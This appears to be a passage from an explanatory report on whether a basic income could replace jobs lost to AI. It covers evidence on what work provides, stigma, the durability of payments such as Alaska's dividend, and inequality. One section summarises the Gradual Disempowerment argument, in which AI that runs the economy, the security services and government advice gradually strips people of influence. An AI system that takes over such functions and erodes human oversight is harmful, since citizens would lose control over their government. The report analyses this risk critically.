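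Giving workers a share of profits would discourage layoffs slightly. If workers received 20% of profits, the sales loss that each firm takes into account would rise from $3,600 to about $4,200, still far below the $30,000 it saves. The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* proposes mandatory severance pay together with government jobs. Severance pay acts more directly than profit sharing because it makes each layoff more expensive. In the model, only a tax on automation equal to other firms' lost sales, $32,400 per job in this example, fully corrects the problem.

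The result is theoretical and depends on several assumptions. It requires that displaced workers earn less afterwards. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The simplest version also fixes wages and assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that relaxing these assumptions does not remove the problem. It has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending fell. The model also includes wages and profits but not what customers gain from lower prices. In the simplest version, firms produce as much as before and sell it for less, so part of what they lose goes to their customers. The claim that everyone loses from the layoffs is therefore much weaker than the claim that a basic income would not prevent them.

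Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that even the finding about basic income applies only to a particular kind. It must be paid equally to people with and without jobs, and its funding must not affect the choice between a worker and a machine. Real taxes often do affect that choice. A payroll tax would make workers more expensive to employ and encourage firms to replace them, while a tax on automation would discourage replacement.

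## Would an income be enough if most people had no paid work?

Even if a government could afford to cover housing, food and care for every household without work, people would still lose whatever their jobs gave them besides pay. They would also have less power over the governments and companies that fund them, and they could end up with far less than the people who own the AI. The loss of work may be the easiest of these to live with, because much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from being jobless in a society that expects people to work. The loss of power is more dangerous, because people could then lose the payment too.

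### What a job provides besides pay

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had all day to themselves, but many wasted the time and became dejected. Jahoda later argued that, besides paying a wage, a job structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and keeps them active. Hobbies and volunteering can do some of this, but she thought they rarely replaced a job completely.

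*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) tested her account by combining 106 studies, mostly from rich Western countries. The table's first two columns of figures show how much more of each benefit employed people reported, in standard deviations. The last column shows how much better people's mental health was when they had one standard deviation more of that benefit and the same amount of the others.

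| Benefit | Employed compared with unemployed | Employed compared with retired | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Money | 0.73 | No clear difference | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear difference | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

The average employed person reports higher status than about 83% of unemployed people. People also don't need an interesting career to benefit from work. *The need for work*, a German survey of 998 people, found that even unskilled manual workers reported more structure, contact, purpose and activity than people without jobs.

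Retired people have far less social contact and activity than workers, but they keep most of their status and are not short of money. Social contact and activity have the weakest links with mental health. People living on a generous basic income might therefore cope more like retired people than like unemployed people, provided that others respected them as much as they respect retired people.

Students and homemakers also reported nearly as many of these benefits as employed people, which suggests that people can find them outside a job. But Paul and colleagues point out that both groups have close ties to work, since students are preparing for it and many homemakers are on leave from a job they expect to return to.

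### Work or cash in a refugee camp

These comparisons can't separate the effect of a job from the effect of its wage, or from the fact that healthier people find jobs more easily. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that separated them. It involved 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, where they could not legally take jobs. The researchers chose by lottery which parts of the camps to offer work. About three days a week for eight weeks, the workers walked around their neighbourhood four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day and paid about $5.30 a week. A cash group received the same amount for answering a short weekly survey, and a control group received $0.60.

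Work raised an index of well-being covering depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by only 0.06, which could be due to chance, although the money was enough to double a refugee's weekly consumption. The workers also felt ill on fewer days and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. After the eight weeks, about 70% of them were willing to work another week for nothing. More than half turned down about $2.50 for answering a survey so that they could work unpaid instead.

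Hussam and colleagues looked for the reason but could not establish it. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference, and the job added little to their social contact. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men ranked themselves higher when they worked and lower when they only received cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Men in this conservative community were expected to provide for their families, so receiving cash without work may have reminded them that they were not doing so.

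This is the best evidence that cash does not replace everything a job provides, but it comes from people in extreme circumstances. They had few other ways to spend their time, and 78% showed signs of depression at the start. We also can't learn much about a lifelong income from eight weeks of cash. Hussam and colleagues warn against assuming the effect would be the same size elsewhere.

The trial also offers some hope for a society without ordinary jobs. The researchers invented the work, which no employer needed, and about seven and a half hours of it a week were enough to make people feel better. Charities or local councils could organise similar tasks for people living on a basic income. However, the refugees had been told that their records would help aid organisations, and people would find it harder to feel useful if they knew a camera could do the job better.

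### How much of the harm is stigma?

Unemployed people are usually poorer than workers, and others often look down on them. Supporters of a future with little paid work argue that a good basic income would end the poverty, and that nobody would look down on people for lacking a job if hardly anyone had one.

The harm unemployment does to well-being is well established. *The Relationship between Unemployment and Wellbeing*, by Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, combined 29 studies that followed people over time. Unemployed people's well-being was 0.32 standard deviations lower than that of employed people, and the gap was 0.76 for the long-term unemployed. Part of the gap arises because people who are already unhappy are more likely to become or stay unemployed, but well-being also fell after people lost their jobs. Earlier research found that the harm remains after accounting for income, so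 lost income can't explain all of it.

The best test of stigma comes from people who stop being unemployed without getting a job. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) followed Germans as they retired. People who retired from a job rated their satisfaction with life at 7.2 out of 10 both before and after. Those who had been unemployed long-term went from 6.1 to 6.5, although their days stayed much the same and their average income rose by only 6%. But nobody expected them to work any more. The gain was clearest among men, who usually face more pressure to have a job.

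Retirement closed only about a third of the gap in life satisfaction. The rest may reflect other differences, such as the unemployed group's lower income and poorer health. Part of the gain may come from no longer having to look for work, but an unconditional basic income would end that duty too.

Other evidence suggests that expectations matter. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies in which unemployment did less harm to life satisfaction where many other people were unemployed, or where voters seemed to attach less importance to work. Gedikli and colleagues found a larger effect in countries with strong work norms, but no significant link in a second test that used each country's exact score. In a later review, *Happiness, Work, and Identity*, the same economists (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2021) report that unemployment lowers life satisfaction but has little effect on day-to-day mood.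 Many unemployed people therefore seem to enjoy their days about as much as workers do, while judging that their lives fall short of what they should be.

The reply is convincing if AI removes most paid work, but much less convincing if it removes a fifth. In that case, people without jobs would still be a minority, and the stigma could even grow if workers felt their taxes were supporting people who did nothing.

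A 25-year-old without work also differs from someone who retires at 62, because she has decades to fill and no career to look back on. The lack of a career may matter less than it seems, since in the German data, men who had often been unemployed earlier in life gained about as much from retiring as those who had not. They did not seem to need a successful career to feel entitled to rest. But no study has followed a generation of young adults who never expected to work.

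### Who needs people who don't work?

When bus drivers strike, the company loses fares and passengers complain to politicians. If the buses drive themselves, the former drivers can't put that pressure on the company by refusing to work, and they can't threaten to leave for a competitor because no competitor needs them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument from employers to governments. Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so they have had reasons to fund schools, extend political rights and keep people reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, taxes on AI profits can replace taxes on wages, and growth no longer requires an educated population. If AI also runs much of the police and army, officials no longer have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. People in such a country could live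 comfortably on a basic income while steadily losing influence over how it is run, and the payment would continue only as long as those in charge wanted it to.

In the milder scenarios, by contrast, a basic income would strengthen people's bargaining position, as long as somebody wants to hire them. A cleaner who can live for six months without wages can refuse a bad job or join a long strike.

#### The comparison with oil states

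The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, argues that such governments have little incentive to look after their people. It calls on legislatures to pass AI taxes before their own governments lose that incentive.

The paper overstates its case when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman has done much better. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare it with Equatorial Guinea, which earned about as much per person from its resources. Oman cut deaths among young children from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rate was still 109 in 2010, because a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

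Resource income therefore doesn't determine how a government treats its people. But the reasons some governments treat them well are only partly reassuring. Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt, and AI surveillance could make revolts much easier to prevent. Norway shares its oil wealth because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. The United States and most of Europe would also start as democracies, which is the best reason to expect them to follow Norway. But Norway's government still relies on its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a government needs neither their work nor their taxes.

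### How well have existing payments lasted?

#### Alaska's dividend

Alaska still pays its oil dividend every year, but its government no longer ties the amount to the fund's returns. A formula set the amount until 2016. That year, facing a multibillion-dollar deficit that legislators had not agreed how to close, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of more than $2,000, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. One serving and two former legislators sued and lost when the Alaska Supreme Court held that lawmakers and the governor could decide each year how to spend the fund's income (Associated Press, 2017).

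The formula is still in state law, but legislators no longer follow it. Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017) reported a 2017 dividend of $1,100 instead of more than $2,300. For 2026, the formula would have given each resident about $3,900, according to Alaska Landmine's *The Sunday Minefield* (2026). In May, the legislature passed a budget with a $1,200 dividend. A later edition of Alaska Landmine reported that this saved $1.5 billion compared with the governor's proposed $3,700, and that legislators spent part of the savings on school maintenance and vocational training.

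The cuts show how attractive a large fund becomes to a government that is short of money. They don't show that politicians stopped caring about Alaskans, since many of the people whose dividends were cut also benefit from the schools. The fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, according to Chilkat Valley News. A smaller dividend may mean a cheaper holiday for a family with wages, but a family that lived on the payment could not get by if it lost two thirds of it.

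#### Ontario's pilot

In 2017, the Canadian province of Ontario began a three-year basic income pilot for about 4,000 people on low incomes. A single person could receive up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of any earnings. During the 2018 election campaign, the Progressive Conservatives said they would let the pilot finish, but they announced its cancellation about a month after taking office. The payments ended in March 2019, and a court refused to overturn the cancellation.

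A government can easily cancel a pilot, because few voters receive the money and everyone knows it is temporary. Ontario's cancellation is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a payment that most of the country lived on. It does show that a politician's promise does little to protect a payment, even for three years.

#### Public pensions

Public pensions are the strongest evidence that large payments can last. America's Social Security has paid monthly benefits since 1940, through wars, recessions and many changes of government. In 2005, President George W. Bush tried to move part of its contributions into private accounts and failed, although his party controlled both houses of Congress.

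Social Security has lasted because tens of millions of voters receive it and most others expect to. People also believe they have earned it through years of contributions. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a payroll tax partly because he expected this belief to stop later politicians from scrapping the programme. The law does not protect future benefits from cuts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to them, and in 1983 Congress voted to raise the full pension age gradually from 65 to 67.

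Pensioners have kept their income for generations even though they can't strike, which is a good counterexample to the claim that only people with useful labour can defend a payment. But workers fund today's pensions and want the system to exist when they retire. People who had never worked also could not say that they had paid in. Even pensions can fall sharply when a government runs out of money. During its debt crisis after 2010, Greece repeatedly cut the pensions of people who had already retired.

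### Can votes and laws protect the payment?

If most adults lived on a basic income, they would be most of the electorate, and a party that proposed to halve the payment would probably lose. Politicians in Alaska have cut the state's dividend even though almost every voter receives it, but those voters had other income and had to weigh the dividend against taxes and public services. Voters who depended on the payment would have much more reason to defend it. Elections seem to help even in Alaska, where lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years since 2020, according to Chilkat Valley News.

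Laws can make cuts harder. Bill Wielechowski, the Alaskan senator who sued over the veto, wants to put the dividend in the state constitution because the formula in ordinary law was not binding. A constitutional rule could set the amount, raise it automatically and require a large majority for any change. It would work best if it also protected the tax or fund that paid for the income, since the rule itself could not create revenue.

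Kulveit and colleagues object that elections and courts may survive in name only. Politicians could come to depend on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and even explain what the law is, until voters could no longer understand or challenge what their government did. An AI-run security service could stop protests before they began. If this happened, people could not rely on a constitutional right to an income, or on any other constitutional right.

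This is a forecast, and no country has come close enough to test it. It also assumes that voters would let governments hand over these powers, although they could still object in elections. If the forecast is right, human control of the police, the army and the courts would matter as much as the payment formula in making a basic income last. The best time to secure both would be while governments still need people's work and taxes, because people could threaten to withhold them. Shared ownership of AI could add some protection by giving people a claim as shareholders, though a government that ignored its constitution could take their shares too.

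### Does inequality matter if nobody is poor?

A generous basic income could end poverty while the gap between recipients and owners of capital kept growing. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of shares in listed companies. Working ability is spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain, but a person can own any number of shares. If income came mainly from ownership instead of work, income inequality would rise towards the much higher level for wealth.

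#### Is the gap wrong in itself?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, not whether everyone has the same amount. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism. If a family has a good home, good healthcare and time for the things it cares about, a sufficientarian sees no injustice in someone else owning a thousand robots.

Egalitarians think the gap can be unjust even then. Some think it is unfair for one person to have much less than another because of bad luck. Others, such as Elizabeth Anderson, object mainly when inequality lets some people dominate others or treat them as inferiors.

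The usual objection to the argument from luck is that it seems to justify levelling down. If a fire destroyed the owners' robots and left the basic income untouched, people would be more equal but nobody would be better off. Egalitarians can answer that equality is only one of the things they value, so the fire could still be bad overall. In practice, the choice would usually be whether to tax the owners more to raise the payment, which would make recipients better off.

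AI would weaken one of the main defences of inequality, which is that high incomes reward effort or give people a reason to work hard. If machines do the work, someone who inherited AI shares could receive a thousand times as much as someone who inherited nothing, even if neither of them works. Defenders of the gap would have to rely on other arguments, such as the need to reward investment or the right to keep property that people acquired fairly, though sufficientarians don't think the gap needs a defence.

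#### When the gap threatens the floor

The two views agree more in practice than in theory, because a large enough gap can stop people from having enough. What counts as enough partly depends on what others have. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. If every child in a wealthy society learned with an expensive AI tutor, a child without one could be left out in the same way. Rich owners can also outbid basic income recipients for land.

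The gap also affects what the economy produces. If basic incomes made up half of a country's spending and rose only with prices, recipients' share of spending would fall to about 3% after 30 years of 10% annual growth. Firms would then have much less reason to design homes, medicines or towns for them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that in the extreme case, land and energy would go to AI operations until people struggled to afford necessities.

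Most importantly, owners could use their wealth to influence politics. They could fund candidates who favour a lower payment, buy media companies or threaten to move their data centres abroad. A sufficientarian who wants everyone to keep having enough therefore has a strong reason to limit the political influence of wealth, even if the wealth itself is harmless.

Sufficientarians and egalitarians would still disagree even if the payment were secure, everyone could get a good home, and rich people had no more political influence than anyone else. Sufficientarians would be satisfied with a payment that rose only when the cost of a decent life did, while egalitarians would want it to rise with the profits from AI as well, so that people without shares also gained as the economy grew.
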